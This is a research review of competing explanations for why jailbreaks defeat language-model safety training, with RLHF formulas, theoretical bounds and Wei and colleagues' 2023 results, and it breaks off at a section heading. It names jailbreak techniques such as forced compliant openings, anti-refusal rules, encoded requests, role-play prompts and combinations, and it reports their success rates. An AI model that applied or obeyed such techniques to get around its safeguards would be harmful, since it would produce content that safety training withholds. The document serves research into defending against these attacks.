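# Do jailbreaks succeed because safety training generalizes poorly to unfamiliar prompts?

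## The hypothesis, its rival and how to tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, for example for help with a crime, but users can often get an answer by asking in another way, such as in a rare language, inside a story, or in code. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt or its context that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it refuses when asked plainly.

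Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work. One hypothesis is that a model learns to refuse from a narrow range of prompts, and this learning doesn't generalize to other kinds. The main rival is that the model detects the harm, but its other training or abilities lead it to comply anyway. More varied safety data should help if the first hypothesis is right, but if the rival is right, jailbreaks could still work even when the data covers every kind of prompt.

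### How a model learns to answer, and then to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, much of it from the Internet. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can pick up biases and toxic language this way. It also learns languages, file formats, ciphers and a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous. The model does not yet reliably do what a user asks. It may follow a question with another question, because text on web pages sometimes does.

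Instruction tuning teaches the model that habit. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then writes new answers and is trained to favor those the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

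Safety training, the part that teaches refusal, uses the same tools. Its simplest form is refusal training, which pairs harmful requests with short refusals for the model to imitate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares imitation with preference optimization and with training on chains of reasoning that justify the decision. Anthropic trains Claude on documents about how Claude should behave, on example conversations, and through reinforcement learning in varied settings, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

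These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the complete training data for a family of models. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.27 million prompts, including about 90,000 (4 percent) from three safety sets. The preference data contained 200,000 prompts, just under 12,000 of them from the safety sets. The final reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no dedicated safety set.

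Numbers like these make the hypothesis plausible but do not establish it, because ninety thousand prompts can include many kinds of request. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that WildGuardMix, one of the three safety sets, contains both direct and adversarial requests, so the training data for a model like Olmo 3 includes some jailbreaks.

### Measuring a jailbreak

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the idea of a jailbreak into a form that researchers can measure. Start with a harmful prompt P. An attack is a transformation τ that turns P into a new prompt, say by adding text or by encoding it. (Some attacks change the system's settings instead.) The target system L responds, and a judge J returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple search for telltale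 words. Over n harmful prompts, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

The judge compares the response with the original request, so a harmless, irrelevant reply does not count as compliance. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which introduced the field's two accounts of jailbreaks, separately labeled such replies "unclear", along with cases where the model did not understand the prompt. A model is not safe just because it cannot read an encoded prompt.

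Two attack success rates are often less comparable than they look. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one may count single attempts while another counts the best of many, and that any judge only approximates the standard the researchers care about. If a judge misclassifies replies in odd formats more often than replies in plain English, its errors will look like an effect of unfamiliar prompts.

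### Two accounts of the failure

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given later. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes this as P_tr(X,Y) ≠ P_te(X,Y), where X is the input, Y is the correct output, and the subscripts mean training and test. A jailbreak typically changes X but not the correct Y, because the request is as harmful as before and the model should still refuse it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) accordingly treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface of the prompt changes the model's answer.

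Wei and colleagues use the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's abilities carry over to unfamiliar prompts but its safety training does not. Suppose a user writes a harmful request in a standard text encoding. Pretraining data contains enough of that encoding for a large model to read it and follow instructions in it, but safety training probably contains no harmful requests in that form. The model decodes the request and answers because nothing taught it to refuse requests in that encoding. This explanation requires the prompt to be outside what safety training covered but within what the model can handle.

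Their other account, competing objectives, can explain jailbreaks that use no unusual format. For example, a user makes a harmful request in plain language but requires the answer to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Wei and colleagues explain the failure in two steps. The model first follows the instruction about the opening, because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions. It then answers the request, because a refusal has become an unlikely continuation. In ordinary text, people seldom refuse right after agreeing enthusiastically.

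The conflict goes back to what training rewards. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, maximized a sum of roughly this form:

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text).

The weights β and γ set how much the model's earlier behavior counts against the new reward. Safety therefore traded off against fluent continuation even during training, and Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model would not remove this trade-off because it is part of the objective. The argument is weaker for recipes that drop one of these terms. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, left out the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, and they call omitting it common practice. But any developer who wants a model to follow instructions and also refuse some of them still has two aims that a prompt can bring into conflict.

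*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the two-way split. Peláez-González and colleagues redefine the two categories by regions of the training data. Competing objectives arise where the region of helpful answers overlaps the region of harmful ones, and mismatched generalization arises in regions that pretraining covered but the preference data did not. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful region with too few examples. This also fits the hypothesis, because it is a failure to generalize from training examples to similar prompts.

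Classifying attacks by their appearance cannot show which account is true. For example, prompts that dictate how an answer begins may also be rare in safety training, and if so, their success fits both accounts equally well. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary.

### What "capabilities override values" can mean

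Loosely stated, the rival is that a model's capabilities override its values. People who say this may mean any of three claims, which relate to the hypothesis in quite different ways.

One is that another trained objective outweighs refusal (competing objectives, as defined above). This can be true regardless of what the model recognizes about the request.

Another possibility is that the model recognizes the harm and complies anyway. Some pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, would mark the request as harmful, but the model would still answer. Evidence of this would refute the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the model does not recognize an unfamiliar prompt as harmful at all. It would still be consistent with a subtler version, in which the model learns to recognize harm from the breadth of pretraining but learns to refuse only on the prompts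 used in safety training. Such a model might recognize a harmful request in a new format and still not refuse it.

The last claim is that the model only ever had a habit of refusing, so there was no value to override. Developers aim to instill values as well as habits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behavior the company intends for Claude. But a model's refusals during training don't show whether it acquired a value or only a habit. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can come to hold different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. To explain misbehavior in fictional ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that where safety data leaves gaps, a model reverts to what pretraining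 taught it to expect. They were not explaining jailbreaks, but the idea extends easily to them. If it is right about jailbreaks, this version of the rival hardly differs from the poor-generalization hypothesis, because a habit of refusing that is tied to certain kinds of prompt is poor generalization.

That leaves the claim about outweighing objectives as the real opponent.

### Unfamiliar by what measure?

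The hypothesis can also fail by becoming untestable. If its defenders call every successful jailbreak out-of-distribution on the ground that the model would have refused a familiar prompt, no jailbreak can count against the hypothesis. Calling a jailbreak out-of-distribution then only restates that it worked, without explaining why.

This slide is easy to make because some researchers do define out-of-distribution data by the model's failure. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unusual inputs, mentions the definition "test samples to which the model cannot generalize" but adopts another, based on how improbable an input is under a reference distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how hard it is to draw the line in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brighten a set of photographs in steps, and the first step lowers an image classifier's accuracy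 from about 94 to 80 percent. It isn't obvious whether those photographs are now out-of-distribution. Applying the label whenever accuracy falls below a set floor would make it depend on the model's errors. A strict definition, which counts an input as in-distribution only if it falls between training examples, doesn't help either. In data with very many dimensions, new examples almost never do, so only the training examples themselves are in-distribution beyond dispute.

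Guérin and colleagues recommend distinguishing whether an input resembles the training data from whether the model gets it right. A model can get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. For jailbreaks, the hypothesis is that unfamiliarity and failure occur together. This is informative only if researchers measure how unfamiliar a prompt is without looking at whether the model failed on it.

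A classifier can show whether the test prompts come from a different distribution than the safety training prompts, using the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). A researcher takes equal numbers of prompts from safety training and from the test, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them and splits them into two parts. The researcher then trains a classifier on one part to predict the labels and measures its accuracy on the other. If both samples come from the same distribution, accuracy stays near 50 percent, with a variance of 1/(4n) for n held-out prompts. With 1,000 held-out prompts the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so even 55 percent accuracy would be good evidence of a shift. The classifier also assigns each prompt a probability of being a test prompt, which can serve as a rough score of its unfamiliarity.

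There are other yardsticks. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, observe that earlier robustness studies tended to assume a shift without measuring it. They compare sets of ordinary user prompts by:

- MAUVE, which measures overlap between two sets of texts after a model has turned each text into a vector
- a depth score for how well one set represents the other
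- perplexity, or how surprising the prompts are to a model fine-tuned on the training set
- BLEU, which counts shared word sequences

Such scores need a baseline, because even random draws from the same pool averaged 0.96 on MAUVE, where 1 means no difference. Perplexity moved least from its baseline, and the two researchers suspect this is because the model has already seen so much text in pretraining. That would be a serious flaw here, because the hypothesis concerns distance from safety training. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) combines two criteria in testing a detector of harmful prompts. Its hardest test set includes only prompts that share very few word pairs with the detector's training data and also use an attack strategy absent from it.

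A shift that a classifier can detect may still be harmless. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023), a simple classifier told two collections of tweets apart with 87 percent accuracy using features from a network with random weights. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) notes that large changes in inputs may do no damage, while imperceptible changes can do a lot of damage. Any classifier will separate encoded text from plain English, whether or not the model refuses the encoded request. A fair test therefore needs to measure how far each prompt is from the safety training data, and to include unfamiliar prompts that the model refuses as well as ones it answers.

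### Four predictions

With an independent measure in hand, researchers can look for differences between the accounts in four places.

If safety training generalizes poorly, attack success should rise with a prompt's measured distance from the safety-training prompts, up to the point where the model no longer understands the request. If competing objectives explain the successes, attack success should rise with how strongly the prompt pushes the model to comply, for example by dictating how the answer opens. A familiar-looking prompt that pushes strongly should then succeed, and the model should refuse an unfamiliar one that doesn't. Prompts that push strongly are often also strangely worded, so a study has to vary one property and hold the other fixed.

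The accounts also differ on whether the model still represents a request as harmful when it complies. Researchers look for a harm representation, a pattern of activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. The simplest version of the hypothesis implies that this pattern is weak or missing during a successful jailbreak, while the claim that the model recognizes harm and complies anyway requires the pattern to be present. Its absence would count against that claim, but its presence would be less decisive, because recognition may have generalized to the new prompt even though refusal did not.

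Adding training data is a more direct test. If the hypothesis is right, a wider range of safety examples should reduce failures even on kinds of attack that the new data left out. If the rival is right, the new examples should help little beyond the cases added, unless they also change which objective takes priority. If gains stop at the added cases, defenders of the hypothesis can still blame poor generalization, so they need to specify in advance how broad the data would have to be. If gains do spread, the model may now be refusing everything, including harmless requests, which only a check for over-refusal can rule out.

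The remaining prediction is that a family of attacks should stop working once developers include it in safety training, because it is no longer unfamiliar. Under the rival hypothesis, the attacks may keep working, because familiarity does not remove the conflict they exploit. To test this, researchers need to know what the model was trained on, which they don't for most commercial systems. They also need to know whether the developer has blocked the attacks with a separate filter, since their failure would then not show what the model learned.

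## What theory predicts about refusal on unfamiliar prompts

Theorists have tried to derive jailbreaks from general facts about learning. Statistical learning theory gives an upper bound on how badly a learned rule can do on data unlike its training data. The RLHF objective yields a formula for the odds that a trained model complies, and the two accounts attribute jailbreaks to changes in different factors of that formula. Two theorems imply that attackers can get past ordinary safety training whatever data it uses. None of this work settles the dispute between the two accounts, because each argument either assumes a value for the disputed quantity or leaves it open.

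### A ceiling on errors

A rule that does well on a large random sample will usually do about as well on fresh examples from the same source. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that this guarantee lapses when the new examples come from a different distribution, because the inequality behind it no longer applies. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a substitute in 2010, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates. In one form it reads

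test error ≤ training error + d + λ.

To apply the theory here, we can treat refusal as a yes-or-no decision about each prompt. Training error is then how often the model wrongly refuses or complies on prompts like those in safety training.

For any two rules that the model could have learned, we can compare how often they disagree on the new prompts with how often they disagree on the familiar ones. The distance d is the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs. For example, two possible rules are "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests that contain certain alarming English words". If they agree on all the safety-training prompts but disagree on 60 percent of encoded prompts, d is at least 0.6. The developer could not tell from a perfect training score which of the two rules the model had learned.

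The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule the model could learn would have on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Encoding a request doesn't change how harmful it is, so λ should be small for a model that can read the encoding. When λ is large, no rule does well on both kinds of prompt. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues' conclusion that, in this case, there is no hope of finding such a rule by training only on familiar prompts.

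Suppose training error is 1 percent, d is 0.6 and λ is 0.02. The bound then allows an error of up to 63 percent on encoded prompts, but the actual error could be zero, because the model may have learned the right rule. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes small terms in a closely related bound as sufficient for success. Large terms remove that guarantee but don't imply failure. The theory is therefore consistent with safety training generalizing poorly but doesn't predict it.

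The bound is also hard to use. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that distances like d are difficult to estimate, since they require a search over every pair of rules. And the bound limits average error over a distribution, while an attacker looks for the worst prompts. On a set containing only prompts an attacker found, d may be so large that the model could fail every time without violating the bound.

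This theory counts wrong decisions whatever their cause, so it has no separate term for competing objectives. But if a prompt still led the model to comply after safety training had covered that kind of prompt, the failure would count as training error and could not be explained by distance from the training prompts.

### The odds of complying after reward training

The RLHF objective gives a more specific prediction. Leave out its pretraining term, and let π₀ be the starting model, π the trained model, x a prompt, y a reply and r the reward. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y|x) that maximize

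Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a constant c (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce this. Then set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

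r(x,y) − β(log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + 1) + c = 0.

Solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β).

Training thus keeps the starting model's distribution and tilts it toward replies that earn more reward. Now divide the replies into refusals and compliant answers, and suppose for simplicity that all replies within a group earn the same reward. If refusing earns Δ more than complying, then

odds of complying = base odds × exp(−Δ/β),

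where the base odds are the starting model's odds of complying with the same prompt. The table shows what this implies for some made-up values, with β = 0.1. It is an illustration and describes no real model.

| Prompt | Base odds | Gap Δ | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Context that favors compliance | 9,999 | 1 | 31% |
| Unfamiliar form, where the learned gap is smaller | 9 | 0.1 | 77% |
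| A milder version of both changes | 999 | 0.5 | 87% |

Raising the base odds of compliance corresponds to competing objectives, as when a prompt asks for a cheerful opening. The model's learned preference for refusing is as strong as before, but it now has to offset higher odds. Shrinking the gap corresponds to mismatched generalization, since the starting model is no more likely to comply than before, but the preference for refusing has not carried over. Because the gap is in an exponent, cutting it to a tenth increases the odds of compliance more here than raising the base odds a thousandfold.

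The bottom row shows why it can be hard to attribute compliance to a single cause. Base odds of 999 alone would give 4 percent compliance, and a gap of 0.5 alone would give 6 percent. Together they give 87 percent, so researchers who removed either change would conclude that they had found the cause.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula is exact only for the prompts used in training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective is an average of separate problems, one for each training prompt, so the best solution for one prompt doesn't constrain the solution for any other. The model's response to an unfamiliar prompt depends on how the weight changes from training affect its behavior on other prompts, which the formula doesn't describe.

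Even on training prompts, real models only approximate the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training, as an approximate optimizer. Some recipes, including Olmo 3's, also set β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then does not depend on the starting model. The base odds then affect the result only through where training starts and how soon it stops.

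Rearranging the formula turns it into a measuring device:

Δ = β × (log of the base odds − log of the trained model's odds).

Anyone with both models can compute this implied gap for any prompt, familiar or not. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how well such implied rewards generalize. On prompts that ask for agreement or disagreement with a statement, they trained models to prefer four replies that agree over four that disagree. The models ranked those replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the models ranked only about 2 percent of pairs correctly, so the learned preference had reversed. Separate reward models, trained on the same data, ranked all the paraphrases correctly. According to Razin and colleagues, the implied rewards failed on paraphrases because making one string of tokens more likely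 can make another string with the same meaning less likely.

That experiment changed the replies but not the prompts. When the subject matter changed instead, for example from general chat to code, implied rewards did about as well as separate reward models, or better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) changed the prompts in a summarization task from Reddit posts to news articles, and found the implied rewards less accurate than a separate reward model. Neither study examined refusal. But a jailbreak that asks for the answer in code or in another language changes the tokens of the reply as well as the prompt, so it could plausibly shrink the gap in the way Razin and colleagues describe.

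The causes of compliance can't be read directly from the formula, for two reasons. First, the starting model for reinforcement learning has usually learned some refusals through supervised fine-tuning, so high base odds of complying with an unfamiliar prompt may reflect earlier safety training that failed to generalize. Second, a small implied gap between the rewards for refusing and complying is evidence of poor generalization only if the reward used in training would have produced a larger gap. If that reward also favors following instructions, an emphatic but harmless instruction can reduce the advantage of refusing even on familiar prompts.

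### Is there always a wording that works?

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They split each prompt into a concept (what the user asks about) and a query (how the user asks), and the attacker may change only the query. They count a jailbreak as successful if the model's total probability of giving a harmful reply is at least p, a small threshold, because the attacker can then expect a harmful reply within about 1/p tries.

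The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which replies are realistic, however the user phrases the query.
- Safety training makes harmful replies less likely but removes none of them.
- By rewording the query, the attacker can move the model's distribution over replies a distance of up to ε toward the harmful ones.

Under these assumptions, if safety training draws a model at random from some range of possible models, the chance that the attacker can jailbreak it is at least

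1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Here n is the number of possible replies, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with the share of replies that are harmful. The factor γ compares the trained models with models spread evenly over all possible distributions of replies. It is large if training concentrates models in the region the attacker can't reach.

The theorem works because a harmful request has many possible harmful answers, which leaves little room for distributions that are safely out of an attacker's reach. Nearly all models would be vulnerable if training scattered them evenly, but safety training is meant to prevent that. If it put every model out of the attacker's reach, γ would be so large that the theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak would drop to zero or below. Su and colleagues state that the result holds as long as training has not concentrated the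 models in an extremely safe area, so "unavoidable" is too strong a word for it.

The assumption about ε is more important here because the two accounts are meant to explain how far rewording can move a model's output. Either poor generalization or a strong conflict between objectives would make ε large. The theorem takes ε as given, so it can't support one account over the other.

Su and colleagues also propose a change to training, and it connects with the odds formula more directly than the theorem does. On a harmful prompt, the drift penalty normally ties the trained model to what the starting model would say to that same prompt. They tie it instead to what the starting model would say to a safer version, which they make by placing a reminder about ethical standards in front. The optimum becomes

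π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x_safe) × exp(r(x,y)/β),

so the relevant base odds are those for the safer prompt. If the reminder lowered the base odds in the illustration from 9 to 1, compliance with the plain request would fall to about a ninth of its former level.

To test this, they trained a public model by direct preference optimization with and without the change, then tried direct requests and ten attack methods on both versions. With the change, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0 to 37.0 percent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 28.4 to 20.9 percent on 100 requests from another set, AdvBench. The score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

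The HarmBench result is weak evidence about jailbreaks because the ordinary version already complied with 27.5 percent of direct requests, and the change cut that figure by four percentage points, almost as much as it cut the average. AdvBench is more informative because both versions refused every direct request, so the whole improvement was in resisting attacks. The effect was smaller with a lighter form of fine-tuning (27.0 to 23.7 percent on AdvBench), and it depended on the wording of the reminder. With the least effective of four reminders, HarmBench success barely changed and AdvBench success rose slightly.

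Su and colleagues improved results on AdvBench without adding new kinds of prompt, which suggests that the penalty for moving away from the starting model contributes to jailbreaks. Generalization still played a part, because they changed the penalty only on training prompts and the benefit had to carry over to the attacks. Experiments that vary how strong the penalty is or where it applies can test its contribution more directly.

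### Prompts as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, arrive at a similar conclusion by another route. They write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

A prompt s then acts as evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the bad component become

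[α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

A long enough run of text that P₋ would readily produce, and P₊ would not, can overcome even a very small α. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than some fixed amount k to the log odds, on average, however long the text already is. They also assume that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, scoring at most γ on a scale from −1 to 1 (this γ is unrelated to the one in the previous theorem). It follows that a prompt of

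(1/k) × (log 1/α + log 1/δ + log 4)

sentences can bring the whole model's expected score below γ + δ, for any small δ.

Their experiments on Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for k. If log 1/α is 18 and k is 5, the bad component has a weight of about one in 66 million, yet with δ = 0.1 the formula gives fewer than five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller would add less than a sentence and a half. A protective instruction at the start helps somewhat more, raising the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to its own length. So do the model's earlier refusals in a conversation, which count as evidence for the good component. Choosing the best of N replies adds only (log N)/k sentences.

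Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to show the opposite of a trait such as agreeableness. They fed text from the copy to the original, which lost its good behavior after about three sentences, close to what a curve fitted to the theory implied. An ordinary pretrained model had a k about one-fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. However, the traits they tested were attitudes and opinions, and a model that turns disagreeable may still refuse dangerous requests.

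In the odds formula, this mechanism resembles a context that raises the base odds. Wolf and colleagues describe effective prompts as out of distribution for the good component, meaning that a well-behaved writer would be unlikely to produce them. Such text could still be common in safety training, which often includes hostile prompts. If the theorem applies to refusal, more varied safety data could make the prompts needed for a jailbreak longer, but not impossible.

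### Which assumptions hold for real systems

The requirement of non-zero probability is easy to meet, because language models normally give every token some probability and multiplying by exp(r/β) never turns a positive number into zero. Even small probabilities matter when users can retry. At the illustration's 0.04 percent, a user who sampled 1,000 independent replies would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one compliant answer. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models attacks that rely on repeated attempts, and finds that their success follows no fixed power law and that the hardest requests in the test set determine how it levels off.

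Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires a component that keeps behaving badly whatever comes before. A small probability of one harmful sentence is not enough, because a model might begin a harmful answer once in a million tries and then break off to refuse. The popular summary of the theorem, that a prompt can bring out any behavior with non-zero probability, leaves this condition out.

The assumption that each sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence is also doubtful. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed on Llama 3.1 8B that the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply follows a power law in the number of examples in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds this pattern into a similar Bayesian model by having evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal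 Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) also discounts examples that repeat one another. Wolf and colleagues allow for a declining k in an appendix, but the decline weakens their most striking result. For example, if total evidence grew with the square root of the prompt's length, doubling log 1/α would quadruple the length needed, and a cap on prompt length would offer more protection than under the original formula.

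Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the weakness in the network's structure instead of in leftover probability. They consider small changes to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. Changes along some directions, called "refusal-escape directions", move the model toward answering but leave its representation of the prompt's harmfulness the same, to a first approximation. These directions would not exist if refusal depended only on that representation.

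Chen and colleagues prove that each escape direction is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. One contribution arises near the output, where the pattern that governs refusal doesn't line up fully with the patterns that carry the harm. This contribution and two other kinds are non-zero at nearly every input unless exact mathematical conditions hold. The model's main layers would have to cancel them while the model still answered harmless requests properly, and from this Chen and colleagues derive a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. In their experiments, successful jailbreaks moved models from refusal to answering largely through the contribution near the output.

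A non-zero direction may be too weak to matter, and users choose whole tokens, so they can't make arbitrary small changes to embeddings. The experiments fit the view that a model can detect harm and comply anyway, but they can't establish it, because Chen and colleagues assume that the model still detects the harm under attack.

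## Tests built on the two explanations, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Wei and colleagues used their two explanations to design jailbreaks, then measured how often the jailbreaks worked. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested, so the success rates don't describe current models. The comparisons between methods are still useful because they show how much this kind of test can reveal about causes.

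### Thirty methods on three models

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, its smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 30 methods each, including a control that sent the request unchanged. The main set had 32 harmful requests, half taken from examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Examples like these had informed the models' safety training, so the requests themselves should have been familiar.

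Wei and colleagues then tested the three strongest methods on 317 more requests written by GPT-4. They kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly, and did not look at the requests until they had collected the data. They labeled all the replies by hand because many were in code or contained encoding errors.

The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered under some of the methods.

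| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Demand for a compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
| Demand for a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that discourage refusing | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request and encoded reply | 34% | 38% |
| Encoded request only | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded reply only | 6% | 3% |
| Most effective popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
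| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |

The strongest combination did about as well on the larger set, succeeding 93 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 87 percent on Claude. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each of the three models.

That last result counts a request as answered if any of 28 attacks worked on it. If each attack had worked on an independent quarter of the requests, at least one would have worked on more than 99.9 percent of them. The result shows that a persistent user could get an answer, but it doesn't help explain why.

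### Changing one ingredient at a time

The controls are more informative. On GPT-4, demanding a compliant opening worked on 22 percent of requests (seven), and demanding a neutral greeting worked on 6 percent (two). Both prompts dictate how the answer begins, so they are about equally unusual, but only the compliant opening makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. The difference therefore favors the competing-objectives explanation, but it is small. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15 percent of the time. Neither prompt worked on any request to Claude.

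Rules that discourage refusing provide better evidence. Wei and colleagues found that these rules worked on eight requests to GPT-4, while inverted rules that encouraged apologies and caveats worked on none. By the same test, a gap this large would have about a 0.5 percent probability if both versions worked equally well. Since the inverted rules look much like the originals, unfamiliar wording can't easily explain the difference.

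The encoding results are harder to interpret. When GPT-4 received encoded requests and could reply in plain English, it answered 9 percent and refused 88 percent. If models fail to refuse encoded requests because safety training never covered them, encoding a request should be enough to prevent refusal. If GPT-4's safety training contained no encoded requests, refusal generalized to most of them.

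Success reached 34 percent only when the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of the model's reply influences whether it refuses, an effect that prompts demanding a compliant opening also exploit. The standard example of mismatched generalization may therefore work in large part because of how the reply begins. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that safety training also lacked encoded refusals, which would make the reply as unfamiliar as the request, although encoding only the reply worked just 6 percent of the time. Encoding either the request or the reply alone had little effect, but encoding both had a considerable one, as in the odds formula, where small shifts in different factors multiply.

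### Why a working attack is weak evidence

A working attack supports the hypothesis behind it only to the extent that the attack would have been less likely to work if the hypothesis were false. Suppose researchers have a 95 percent chance of finding a working attack if their hypothesis is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, finding one multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. These figures are invented, but working attacks were easy to find without a theory in 2023. A role-play prompt from a public sharing site succeeded on 75 percent of requests to GPT-4, a higher rate than any of the simple methods that Wei and colleagues derived from one of the two explanations achieved.

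Researchers can also adjust a prompt until it works. Testing on the 317 unseen requests guards against prompts that suit only the original 32, but it can't correct for the choice of which attacks to build. Wei and colleagues helped by publishing their failures too. For example, GPT-4 refused 84 percent of requests in which numbers replaced some of the letters. But to use such cases as evidence, one would need to know whether this disguise was closer to the safety-training data than the encoding that worked better, and Wei and colleagues had no measure of that distance.

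Sorting attacks between the two explanations takes judgment. Wei and colleagues put requests to avoid long words under competing objectives, because such requests make the model's usual professional-sounding refusals unlikely. They put requests for unusual output formats under mismatched generalization. Both kinds of request constrain the style of the reply, and either could have gone in the other category.

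Combined attacks make it even harder to tell why a jailbreak succeeds. The simplest combination that Wei and colleagues tried included a demand for a compliant opening, an instruction discouraging refusals, and an encoded request. It succeeded on 56 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 66 percent of those to Claude. If the three ingredients were tried separately and their successes were statistically independent, at least one would succeed on about 61 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 48 percent of those to Claude. The combination did no better than this estimate on GPT-4. It did better on Claude, but without tests that leave out each ingredient in turn, the results don't show which ones mattered.

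A prompt can be unfamiliar even when each of its parts is familiar. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, use this to explain a rise in attack success from 14.3 to 71.4 percent on an open OpenAI model. Those rates represent one and five successes across only seven categories of harm. The rival explanation also predicts a rise, because each added part tends to make the prompt more insistent.

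### A model that refused role play, and one that could not read code

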